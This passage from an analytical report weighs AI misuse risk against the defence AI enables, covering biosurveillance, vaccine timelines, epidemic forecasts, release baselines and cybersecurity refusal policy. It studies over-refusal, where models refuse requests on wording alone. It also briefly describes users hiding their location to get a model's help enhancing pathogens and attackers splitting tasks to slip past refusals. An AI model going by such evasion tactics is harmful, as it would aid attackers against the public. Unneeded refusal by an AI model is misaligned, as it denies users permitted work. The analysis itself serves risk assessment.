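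Righetti estimates that if AI could teach laboratory skills and help plan an attack, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) reviewed the model, and their median estimates were 2,000 and 8,000. The 90% range around the 14,000 is 1,200 to 305,000. These figures are medians of simulated values, and the averages would be higher because they give the rare worst cases full weight.

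The increase of 12,000 deaths doesn't account for the harm that AI defences would prevent. Righetti uses the same 20% and 2.5 million with and without AI, and bases the death toll on past epidemics, which amounts to assuming that the world will respond about as well as it has before. Counting AI defences would lower both numbers. Because attackers' AI multiplies expected deaths by seven, defences would have to prevent about 86% of them (1 − 1/7) to return to the baseline. Halving the chance of an epidemic and cutting its death toll by 70% would almost be enough. With the reviewers' figures, defences would have to prevent 75%.

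Good preparation might also deter people from attempting biological attacks. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) bases a US strategy on this idea. Deterrence would lower the share of people who attempt an attack, but such attacks are so rare that the effect would be hard to measure.

| Defence | Steps AI can shorten | Steps that mostly depend on other things |
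|---|---|---|
| Earlier detection | Sorting genetic data, spotting unusual patterns | Collecting and sequencing samples, officials' decision to act |
| Tests | Design | Patient samples, approval, manufacture |
| Drugs and vaccines | Choosing a target, design | Human trials, manufacture, delivery, uptake |
| Masks and clean air | Planning | Manufacture, installation, people's willingness to use them |

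### What acting 30 days earlier is worth

Early in an outbreak, while almost everyone can still catch the disease and nobody is trying to stop it, cases grow exponentially. If they double every *T* days, officials who act *Δ* days earlier face fewer cases by a factor of:

$$2^{\Delta/T}$$

If cases double every 7 days and officials act 30 days earlier, the number of cases when they act is smaller by a factor of 2<sup>30/7</sup>, or a little over 19. An outbreak that began with one case would have about 1,000 cases on day 70 and 20,000 on day 100. The factor depends heavily on the doubling time. It is about 1,000 if cases double every 3 days and only 4.4 if they double every 14 days.

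This is the difference in cases on the day officials act, and the difference in deaths depends on how well they then control the spread. If they isolate patients and trace contacts well enough to shrink the outbreak, later cases are roughly proportional to the number at the start, so deaths also fall about 19-fold. If they only slow the spread, acting early mostly delays the peak, which helps most when a treatment or vaccine arrives in the meantime. If they spend the 30 days deciding whether the alarm is real, the early detection prevents no cases or deaths.

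### Looking for new pathogens in sewage

Most sewage monitoring looks for known pathogens. *Metagenomic sequencing* reads fragments of genetic material from everything in a sample, so it can pick up a virus that nobody was looking for. However, it provides less data on any one pathogen, as *Machine learning-enabled wastewater-based surveillance for emerging pathogen detection and monitoring* explains. Most genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria and similar microbes. *Sequencing the wastewater virome* cites a study that could match fewer than 0.6% of fragments to viruses, even with methods that concentrate viruses, and most of the viruses in sewage infect bacteria or plants. Laboratories therefore have to read an enormous number of fragments to find a few from a human virus.

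A US network called CASPER already does this. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* presents data from 1,206 samples that the network collected between December 2023 and December 2025 at 27 sites serving 13 million people in nine states. CASPER reads about a billion pairs of fragments per sample. Its results for the COVID-19 virus, influenza A and RSV (a common respiratory virus) followed the trends in targeted sewage tests and patient data. This is good evidence that the method can track known viruses, but it doesn't show how soon the network would detect a new one.

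Researchers use simulations to estimate how early biosurveillance would detect an outbreak. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a SecureBio team that Kaufman co-leads, develops early warning systems for biological threats. Its *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification* introduces a tool that calculates how many people would be infected before an alarm, though some of the tool's inputs are rough. One such estimate is that $1.5 million of sequencing a year would raise an alarm once 0.2% of people had been infected, and that ten times as much sequencing would lower that to 0.02%. Another is that a complete system costing $10 million a year could detect a new pathogen before one person in 1,000 was infected.

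In a city of 10 million where cases double every 7 days from a single infection, an outbreak would reach 0.2% of the population, or 20,000 people, on about day 100, and 0.02%, or 2,000 people, on about day 77. Ten times as much sequencing would therefore detect the outbreak about 23 days sooner. In this example, delivering laboratory results a week sooner would gain as much time as doubling the amount of sequencing.

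AI can speed up the analysis. *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes a US system costing up to $100 million a year in which AI would analyse billions of fragments a day. But someone still has to collect the samples and run the machines. The Nucleic Acid Observatory compares deep weekly sequencing of sewage, where sequencing is the main cost, with daily sequencing of nasal swabs, where collecting the swabs costs most. IFP says its plan is feasible partly because sequencing is getting cheaper, so an estimator shouldn't credit AI with everything the system detects.

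The gain also depends on when doctors would have noticed the outbreak. If a disease quickly puts many people in hospital, doctors might notice it well before 20,000 people were infected, in which case sewage monitoring would gain no time. Monitoring would help most with a disease that spreads for weeks before anyone becomes seriously ill. Hospitals can use metagenomic tests too, but these usually cost $1,000 to $2,500 each, according to *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics*, and doctors often order them only after routine tests find nothing.

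### When the factory sets the date

Suppose a company needs 60 days to design a vaccine and 90 days to test it. It can start preparing a factory on the first day, because it uses a standard production method, but this takes 240 days. Delivery takes another 30. The first people get the vaccine on day:

$$\max(\text{design} + \text{trials},\ \text{factory}) + \text{delivery}$$

If AI cuts the design time from 60 days to 10, the vaccine still arrives on day 270, because the company has to wait for the factory.

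| Factory ready after | Design takes 60 days | Design takes 10 days | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 days | day 270 | day 270 | 0 |
| 120 days | day 180 | day 150 | 30 |

Even with the quicker factory, the company gains only 30 of the 50 days it saved on design. It would gain all 50 if it couldn't start preparing the factory until the design was finished. An estimator therefore needs to know which steps can run at the same time.

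Design can account for little of the time it takes to get a vaccine authorised. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise it until December.

The 19-fold factor rarely applies to vaccines, even when they arrive 30 days earlier. If cases doubled every 7 days from a single infection, they would pass 50 million by day 180. By the time a vaccine is ready, either other measures have slowed the outbreak or a large part of the population has already been infected. If restrictions hold deaths at 5,000 a day, a vaccine that arrives 30 days earlier prevents at most 150,000 deaths. That benefit is large, but it grows in proportion to the days gained instead of doubling with each week gained. It is smaller if people refuse the vaccine, and designing the vaccine faster does not reduce refusal.

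### The 100 Days Mission

The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to have approved rapid tests, an authorised first treatment, and an authorised vaccine ready for large-scale production within 100 days of a declared pandemic threat. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026) calls the target "not yet achievable in many areas".

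The 100 days don't include the time before authorities declare a threat or the time needed to produce and deliver enough vaccine for everyone. An estimator who assumed that a vaccine protects people from day 100 would overstate the benefit, even if developers met the target.

Tests are routinely not ready by the deadline. In a 2025 assessment, more than 90% of the people consulted named access to patient samples and reference materials as a critical constraint. AI can help design a test, but developers need these samples to prove that it works.

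Vaccines are making slow progress through trials. Only three candidates for the diseases in the yearly scorecard had moved up a phase since the previous edition. One for Ebola and one for Rift Valley fever entered phase 2, and one for mpox entered phase 3. Research funding for priority diseases other than COVID-19 fell by 29% in 2024. In August 2025, BARDA, the US agency that funds medicines for health emergencies, ended 22 projects with a listed value of $500 million that were based on mRNA, the technology in Moderna's vaccine. Spending on platform technologies, which developers can adapt to many diseases, rose by 21% in 2024, but the Secretariat warns that US policy changes could reverse this.

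These cuts make the baseline harder to choose. If they delay trials by 60 days while AI saves 20 days, medicines arrive 40 days later than before. The 20 days still count as a benefit of AI, because without it the delay would be 60 days. But an estimator who assumes that trials and factories work as well as they used to will predict too few deaths.

Better detection and faster medicines would also save lives in natural outbreaks. Outbreaks in 2025 included mpox in 20 African countries, Ebola in Uganda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and Marburg virus in Tanzania and Ethiopia. An estimator can list this benefit separately, like the benefit of preventing computer crimes that don't involve AI, so that it doesn't hide a rise in deliberate attacks.

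### What AI has shortened so far

The Secretariat says that AI is reducing development times from years to months, but its main examples do not yet show this. VaxSeer, a tool from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommends which flu strains a vaccine should target. Its choices did better than the World Health Organization's in nine of ten past seasons. Better choices could make vaccines more effective, but they don't make them arrive sooner. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine research, plans a "Pandemic Preparedness Engine" that would combine data from the whole development process to find promising vaccines faster.

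Red Queen Bio, a company founded in 2025, uses AI to design antibodies, proteins that attach to a virus and can stop it from infecting cells. It makes and tests them in the laboratory, then uses the results to improve its models. It is starting with bird flu and other influenza viruses and plans its first human trials for 2027, according to *OpenAI-backed Red Queen Bio designs antibodies with AI* (Constantin, 2026).

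| Work | Stage | Result or aim |
|---|---|---|
| CASPER | In use | Tracks known viruses in sewage |
| VaxSeer | Tested on past flu seasons | Better strain choices in 9 of 10 seasons |
| Red Queen Bio's antibodies | Laboratory | First human trials planned for 2027 |
| CEPI's engine | Planned, as of January 2026 | Meant to find vaccine candidates faster |

CASPER is the only one of these in use, and its results depend mainly on sequencing. None of the four measures how many days AI saved in a real outbreak, which is the number an estimator needs.

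AI could eventually shorten some of the testing too. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced that it would phase out animal testing requirements for some drugs, including antibodies, and encouraged developers to use alternatives such as computer models. Replacing animal tests would save developers time on top of the time saved by faster design, although they would still need human trials.

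### Protection that works against any pathogen

Good masks, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can work before anyone has identified the pathogen. Suppose each infected person infects two others a week later, so cases double every 7 days. If masks and cleaner air prevent 30% of infections, each person infects 1.4 others and cases double about every 14 days. After 100 days, each original case leads to about 120 new cases a week instead of 20,000.

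This is a larger effect than acting 30 days earlier, and it doesn't depend on an alarm if the filters are already running. But AI contributes little to it, because factories have to produce the equipment, building owners have to install it, and people have to wear the masks. An estimator should include this protection in the baseline if it would exist anyway, and credit AI only with improvements it makes, such as a cheaper filter.

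### A forecast that seems to include defence

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study that can seem to show defence nearly cancelling the risk from AI. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Participants then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios in which AI had gained particular abilities, and for some of those scenarios with safeguards in place.

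| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for the year |
|---|---|
| No assumption about AI | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are controls on access. Participants assumed that AI companies kept their models' parameters private and stopped users from getting around restrictions, and that the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. These measures make an attack harder to carry out, like the developer's safeguards in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, but they don't detect outbreaks or treat anyone. The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% is therefore a reduction in gross risk and shouldn't count as defensive credit.

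Companies already have to watch for people who evade such controls. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) mentions five such cases that Anthropic has made public. The users hid which country they were in and asked Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins.

Subtracting a credit for defences from these forecasts could also count those defences twice. Participants were predicting what would happen in 2028, so they presumably allowed for the detection systems and medicines they expected to exist by then.

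Most of the experts expected AI to reach these abilities between 2030 and 2040, but OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025. It doesn't follow that the risk is now 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a later trial in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The nonprofit Active Site had 153 novices spend eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Of those who could use language models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that was not statistically significant.

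Before the trial, Parry and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts for their predictions. After 65 of them saw the results, their median estimate for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a future trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The trial used models from mid-2025, which were much less capable than today's, so it is only weak evidence about the present risk. These estimates also include laboratory accidents, which an estimate of misuse should leave out.

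### Growing biodefence as fast as AI

Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, expect AI to help attackers faster than defenders, because AI tools can improve much more quickly than anyone can build the physical infrastructure that biodefence needs. According to Constantin, Scharfman also told the Wall Street Journal that attackers can take as long as they want, while defenders don't have years to design a response.

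Red Queen Bio proposes "defensive co-scaling", which it describes in a press release from the antibody company AbTherx (2026) as mapping the biological threats that AI makes possible and building medicines against them at the pace of the most advanced AI. It argues that traditional biodefence has flat budgets and can't keep up unless it draws on the same models, computing power and money that drive AI forward. Red Queen Bio is making the case for its own business, in which OpenAI also has an interest because it led the company's first funding round, of $15 million, according to The Star's *OpenAI backs startup aiming to block AI-enabled bioweapons* (2025).

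Red Queen Bio has raised $36 million, about 7% of the listed value of the mRNA projects that BARDA ended. More computing power can improve the company's designs, but it won't build a factory or make volunteers in a trial respond sooner.

Better designs could still ease the manufacturing problem. Nikolai Eroshenko, the company's chief executive, argues that tighter-binding antibodies work at lower doses. A factory that makes 100 kilograms a month could treat 100,000 people at one gram each, or a million people at a tenth of a gram. Only human trials can establish whether tighter binding in the laboratory lowers the dose that much in patients.

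OpenAI is also giving vetted developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, a specialised biology model, as it announced in May in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. This differential access can help these developers get ahead on research, but they will still depend on trials and factories.

The best way to avoid those delays is to finish the slow steps before an outbreak. In the vaccine example, a company that had already tested its product and prepared its factory would need only the 30 days for delivery instead of the full 270. But this works only if the product protects against the pathogen that appears, and someone has to pay for trials and factories that may never be needed.

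An estimator should not count a medicine as preventing deaths in the current year unless it has passed its trials and manufacturers can produce it. For later years, the estimator should multiply the deaths the medicine would prevent by the chance that it will be ready. If a medicine had a 10% chance of being ready by 2030 and would then prevent 30% of deaths, it would reduce that year's expected deaths by 3%, or 420 of the 14,000 in Righetti's estimate.

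## Whether a model should get credit for the defence it enables

In the worked example, defenders' use of AI prevented $84 million of the harm that criminals with AI would otherwise have done. That figure is for AI as a whole, but a company about to release one model has to decide what share of the prevented harm it may subtract from that model's risk. People who accept the $84 million figure can still disagree about that share.

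### Why the benefit should count

The simplest argument for credit is that a release helps both attackers and defenders, and a ban stops both effects. Suppose a model would help attackers do $30 million of harm a year and help defenders prevent $50 million. A regulator who counts only the help to attackers, and forbids any release that adds more than $20 million of harm a year, would block it. Losses would then be $20 million a year higher than if the regulator had allowed it. As long as defenders gain something, ignoring that gain makes every release look worse than it is, so any resulting mistakes are too restrictive.

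In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Saxe hopes that each human security engineer might eventually have a hundred AI agents finding and repairing weaknesses. Building such systems will take large companies as well as students, hobbyists and independent researchers, whom restrictions keep from using the best models. Saxe also thinks that earlier tools that caused the same fears helped defenders more than attackers. One example is Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits that security staff use to test their own networks.

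Saxe adds that extra zero-days give attackers little, because they can already break into most networks. If a shortage of zero-days had been holding them back, break-ins would have surged by now. But the same point weakens the case for credit, since fixing a zero-day stops few attackers if they have other ways in. Most of the benefit would have to come from more routine work that Saxe also recommends, such as closing exposed administration pages and adding two-factor login. Companies could have done much of that without a frontier model.

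Saxe accepts that locking down a model may one day be right if the evidence supports it. The PaperCut campaign in August, in which an attacker's AI agents broke into 395 organisations, is some evidence for a lockdown, though it is only one campaign and doesn't show a surge in attacks.

### Who gains more from published research

A similar dispute arose in 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. Other researchers published similar models and justified this with an argument from computer security, that attackers would build their own anyway and defenders need to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined when that argument holds. They considered only whether publication increases or reduces misuse, not other benefits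 such as economic growth.

| Factor | For attackers | For defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Having the knowledge anyway | They may discover it or get it from one another | They may discover it or already know of the danger |
| Ability to use it | Depends on skill, money and what else an attack needs | Depends on skill, money and what else a defence needs |
| People working on a solution | | Publication may attract more of them |
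| Existence of a good solution | | Some weaknesses have none |
| Cost of spreading the solution | | Low for a website, high for millions of door locks |

Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. A detailed research paper therefore helps different attackers than a finished tool does, and a company can change the balance by choosing what to publish.

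These factors favour publishing software flaws. Developers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so they learn less from publication.

Other fields lack some of these advantages. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Some viruses have no vaccine, so knowing how to make such a virus may help an attacker without giving doctors anything they can use. Similarly, the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better shelter against nuclear weapons.

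Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse resembled the locks more than the software. Criminals had used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which worked because people recognise one another by voice, a habit nobody can patch. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but it would have to listen to people's calls and would sometimes flag real callers. Attackers can also use a detector to discard the fakes it catches. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of AI cases.

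They wrote before language models could find serious software flaws. When Mythos Preview finds a bug in Firefox, an ordinary update fixes it, so this use of AI has most of the advantages they saw in software. But those advantages have shrunk because attackers can now turn some fixes into exploits within hours. A general-purpose model can also imitate people and advise on biology as well as write code, so its developer can't take a good record in software as evidence that defenders will also have the advantage in fraud or epidemics.

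### Would defenders have had it from another model?

Someone can oppose automatic credit and still accept that models help defenders. Any claimed benefit should be tested by asking whether another model would have provided it, whether defenders could get it without the harm, whether it will arrive in time, and whether anyone will deploy it.

To apply the test about other models, suppose companies would lose $100 million a year without AI. Models already on the market let attackers cause another $60 million in losses and let defenders prevent $40 million, so losses are $120 million. A new model would raise those two figures to $90 million and $50 million, bringing losses to $140 million. The new model would account for only $10 million of the $50 million prevented, because defenders could already prevent the other $40 million with existing models.

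A company can measure a model's effects against a world without AI or against the world with existing models, but it has to use the same baseline for the misuse the model enables and the defence it enables.

| Harm attackers add | Harm defenders prevent | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|
| $90m, compared with no AI | $50m, compared with no AI | +$40m |
| $30m, compared with existing models | $10m, compared with existing models | +$20m |
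| $30m, compared with existing models | $50m, compared with no AI | −$20m |
| $90m, compared with no AI | $10m, compared with existing models | +$80m |

The top row gives the effect of all AI so far, including the new model, and the next row gives the effect of the new release. The other two results are wrong. A company could reach the −$20 million in good faith by comparing its model's hacking ability with a rival's and then counting every flaw that its customers fixed.

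Companies already use several baselines. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists human performance, the models available at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. As of October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and it would have to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

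A few of these policies also took benefits into account. Google DeepMind's policy allowed lower security if the benefits of releasing a model's parameters outweighed the risks, and Meta's made benefits a factor in deciding how to release models below its most serious danger threshold.

Williams and colleagues doubt that a rival's risky model makes a company's own safeguards pointless. For misuse risk to stay the same when the company weakens its safeguards, attackers would have to know about the rival's model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The same conditions apply to defenders. A hospital may not know that another model could search its software, or may have built its systems around the one it uses now. The existence of a similar model is therefore a reason to reduce both the harm and the credit assigned to the company's model, but not automatically to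 zero. A company that reduces its estimate of harm because attackers could use a rival's model should reduce the credit it claims for the same reason.

Measuring each release against the last one also lets small increases accumulate, which Williams and colleagues compare to a frog in slowly heating water. If a regulator lets each release add as much as $20 million, five releases in a row can add $100 million without any breaking the rule.

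When two companies release similar models, it can also look as if neither release had any effect. Suppose either model alone would add $30 million of harm and prevent $10 million. Once one company has released its model, the other's release changes nothing, so each company can say that its own release made no difference. Yet together they have raised losses by $20 million. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who is exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold every owner liable.

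Shevlane and Dafoe avoid this problem by telling researchers to ignore the likelihood that someone else will publish the same work, and to choose the rule they would like the whole field to follow. This approach can also favour giving a model credit for the defence it enables, because defenders would lose the whole benefit if every company withheld its model. Someone estimating misuse risk can report both the effect of one release and the combined effect of all similar releases.

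Saxe also argues that if American companies stop releasing strong open-weight models, businesses may run Chinese ones instead. Saxe thinks letting those models run commands on vital computer systems is a greater danger than the extra help American releases give attackers. This is a reason to consider what people would use if a model weren't released, but Saxe doesn't estimate either risk.

### Could defenders have it with the harm removed?

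Suppose the company in the example could instead release its new model with strong safeguards, or only to approved defenders. This restricted version would add $5 million of harm and prevent $6 million, so losses would fall by $1 million, while an unrestricted release would raise them by $20 million. Compared with the restricted version, the unrestricted release would prevent $4 million more harm but add $25 million more.

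A release can fail this test even if it lowers total harm. If the unrestricted model prevented $35 million instead of $10 million, losses would fall by $5 million. But the restricted version would lower losses by $16 million if it prevented $21 million.

Biologists had a long argument about this in the 2010s, over *gain-of-function* research. The term covers any experiment that gives an organism a new ability, but the dispute was about making viruses more dangerous to people. Two groups had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Supporters said such work would help health officials recognise dangerous viruses in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics feared that an accident or a theft could start a pandemic.

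Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started from the Nuremberg Code's rules for experiments on people, which require that an experiment's benefits justify its risks and that no other method could provide those benefits. From a rate of two laboratory infections per 1,000 laboratory-years, they estimated that ten US high-containment laboratories working for ten years would have a nearly 20% chance of at least one infection. With at least a 10% chance that an infection would spread widely, the programme would carry a risk of roughly 2% or more of causing a large outbreak.

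Lipsitch and Galvani mainly argued that scientists had alternatives, which they expected to be more useful as well as safer. Scientists could study single viral proteins instead of whole viruses, compare the genes of existing strains, or work on vaccines against all types of flu. The same mutation can have different effects in different strains, so a list of dangerous mutations from a few altered viruses would be a poor guide to the next pandemic. Lipsitch and Galvani accepted that fully understanding how flu spreads would eventually require work with whole viruses.

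The US government paused funding for some of this research on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014, according to its biosecurity advisory board (NSABB, 2016). The National Institutes of Health then commissioned the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to analyse the risks and benefits, and also commissioned a separate ethical analysis.

*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarised Gryphon's three-part analysis. The team calculated how the probability and consequences of an accidental outbreak would change if laboratories used altered viruses instead of natural ones. It assessed theft and sabotage with a partly numerical method. It described in words the benefits of each kind of research and whether other methods could provide them.

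Gryphon could compare accident risks with one another, but it described benefits in phrases such as "uniquely critical", which can't be subtracted from a number of expected deaths, so it did not produce a single net figure. It also found that the benefits varied with the kind of experiment. Altering flu viruses so that they grow better in production was essential to making enough vaccine and had no near-term substitute. Experiments on how animal flu viruses become more transmissible helped officials assess new threats, but other data contributed more.

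These findings partly answer Lipsitch and Galvani, because some benefits had no safer source, but they are a much weaker defence of the most disputed experiments. Gryphon used work with natural viruses as its baseline for risk, partly because many of the alternatives use them. But if the alternative is a computer simulation, which can't infect anyone, the whole risk of working with the altered virus counts, including the part that a natural virus would also pose.

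People also disagree about how closely an alternative has to match the original. US rules allowed some of these experiments only if no safer method could answer the same *scientific question*. Lipsitch and Galvani wanted the test to be whether safer methods could bring the same *public health benefit*, which would rule out more experiments. Evans (2018), in *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, likewise objects that the policy overlooks how different experiments can serve the same values. For AI, a narrow test would be whether something else can find flaws as well as the new model can, while a broad test would be whether the company could prevent as many break-ins by paying for two-factor login.

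Refusing to count any benefit that has a substitute would go too far, since the substitute may deliver only part of the benefit. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis, describes a more workable version of the critics' position, in which the extra benefit of a riskier approach over a safer one must exceed its extra risk. In the example, the unrestricted release fails this test because its extra benefit is $4 million and its extra risk is $25 million.

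On AI, Saxe would reply that restricted access excludes people who might build the best defensive tools, and prevents little harm if attackers have open-weight models anyway. Both points can change the figures for the restricted version, but the estimator still has to make the comparison.

### Does it arrive in time, and will anyone deploy it?

Benefits that arrive after the period of an estimate don't count towards it, and they also tend to fail the test of whether other models could have provided them. If a company needs three years to build a new model into its security systems, better models will probably exist by then and could do the same work. The earlier model should get credit only for what the company gains by having started sooner.

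The largest hoped-for benefits are least certain at the deployment stage. Saxe agrees that what matters is "who adopts the capabilities in what way and how fast", and the hundred agents for each engineer depend on systems that nobody has invented yet. An estimator should therefore discount the benefit for the chance that nobody builds them, as well as for slow adoption. Developers can make deployment more likely. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers prepare defensive tools and guidance and release them before, or instead of, the parts that help attackers.

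Attackers also face delays and adoption problems, so the same four tests apply to the harm. In the running example, suppose two thirds of attackers use the model and can do 60% of their extra harm in the first year, while half of defenders use it and can get half of their benefit in that year.

| | Harm added | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with a world without AI | $90m | $50m |
| Beyond what existing models allow | $30m | $10m |
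| Beyond what the restricted version allows | $25m | $4m |
| Possible in the first year | $15m | $2m |
| After allowing for who uses it | $10m | $1m |

In this invented case, the unrestricted release does $9 million more harm in its first year than the restricted one. Other inputs could reverse the result. But someone who applied the tests only to the right-hand column would compare $1 million of prevented harm with $90 million of added harm, which is the bias Saxe objects to.

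### Credit for a single request

Companies also make this decision on a much smaller scale, each time a user asks a model for help with computer security. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose a way to decide which requests a model should refuse. Most of them work at Irregular, an AI security company. They found that three leading models refused one request and carried out another that asked for identical actions, because only the introductory wording differed. Since anyone can lie about their purpose, they would judge a request by its technical content, on five properties:

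- *Offensive Action Contribution* is how much of an attack the answer would complete.
- *Offensive Risk* is how much harm that attack could do.
- *Technical Complexity* is how much expertise the answer supplies.
- *Defensive Benefit* is how much the answer could improve someone's security.
- *Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users* is how often honest users ask for such things.

A model that checks a company's code for common flaws contributes little to an attack. If it also writes an exploit for each flaw, its contribution is meaningful, and if it then finds victims and attacks them, it does nearly all of the work. Expert-level answers help unskilled attackers and unskilled defenders more than easy answers do, since easy answers add little to what either group could find online.

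A company can use the ratings to set a policy as strict as it likes. The strictest example from Linder and colleagues allows only requests with low offensive risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. Their other examples use all five properties.

Linder and colleagues assess the harm from one answer but add up the benefit over all users. Their reason is that a few capable attackers do most of the damage, while the benefits are spread over many people. This is sensible for rating requests, but one figure can't be subtracted from the other as they stand. Suppose a certain kind of answer prevents $50 of harm on average when an honest user gets it and causes $200,000 when an attacker does. Comparing the harm from one answer with the benefit of one answer would mean always refusing. But if one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, answering all 10,000 prevents about $500,000 of harm and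 causes $200,000. If ten in 10,000 come from attackers, answering them all causes $2 million of harm and the company should refuse.

The answer therefore depends on how often attackers make the request, which is not one of the five properties. Linder and colleagues suggest adding it later and note that the ratio of malicious to legitimate use may matter more than legitimate use alone. They also acknowledge that an attacker can split a job into harmless-looking requests, so a company that judges each one separately can miss their overall purpose.

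### Whether a developer can remove only the offence

The trade-off would mostly disappear if developers could build a model that was good at defence and bad at attack. Moonshot, a Chinese company, tried something close to this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that it announced in October 2026. Nobody can monitor or recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so any restriction has to be built into the model.

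*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploiting flaws as its training went on. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the model's practice exercises. It removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with both left in. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The models got the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of their choice.

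| Model | Share of exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The figures for K3 and DeepSeek come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. Removing hacking skills from K3.1 Pro doubled the share of tasks it failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Most of the ability to attack seems to have come with general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

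The previous model, K3, gives some reason to think the skills can diverge further. According to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best US models completed 28.5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* contrasts such results with K3's strong general scores. It suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 on answers from Claude, which refuses advanced hacking requests. This is conjecture, and the next model's jump to 81% suggests that any such gap doesn't last with further training.

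Moonshot would need to run the same comparison on finding and repairing flaws to know whether the removal favoured defenders. Security material teaches both attack and defence, so a model trained on less of it may also be worse at defence. If repair scores also fell by 9.5 points, the removal would have made the model weaker at both without changing the balance much. If they hardly fell, the removal would have kept most of the benefit with somewhat less harm.

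Moonshot justifies the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. But DeepSeek's open model is a better baseline for attackers than closed models, because the owners of closed models watch for abuse and block it. DeepSeek's model scored slightly higher than K3.1 Pro, so the release probably added little to what attackers could already do, whereas the version without the removal would have given them something new.

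Defenders could also use DeepSeek's model, and many could use stronger closed ones, so K3.1 Pro adds even less for them. It should get defensive credit mainly for helping organisations that can't use closed models, such as those that aren't allowed to send their code to an outside company, or the Chinese-owned firms that Anthropic bars from using its models.

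## Which decisions call for a gross figure and which for a net one

Companies and governments need estimates of misuse risk for at least four decisions: when to require safeguards, whether to release a model, whom to give access, and where to spend money on defence. A figure that is right for one of these decisions can be misleading for another.

The previous section began with a model that would help attackers do $30 million of harm a year and help defenders prevent $50 million. Its gross misuse risk is $30 million a year, but on net it would reduce losses by $20 million a year.

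### When to require safeguards

Attackers still do $30 million of harm with this model, and the company may be able to stop most of that cheaply. Suppose a filter costs $1 million a year and prevents $25 million of the attackers' harm, but also blocks defensive work worth $2 million. Losses would fall by another $23 million. Someone who saw only the net figure, and not the gross one, might miss this opportunity and conclude that the model needs no safeguards.

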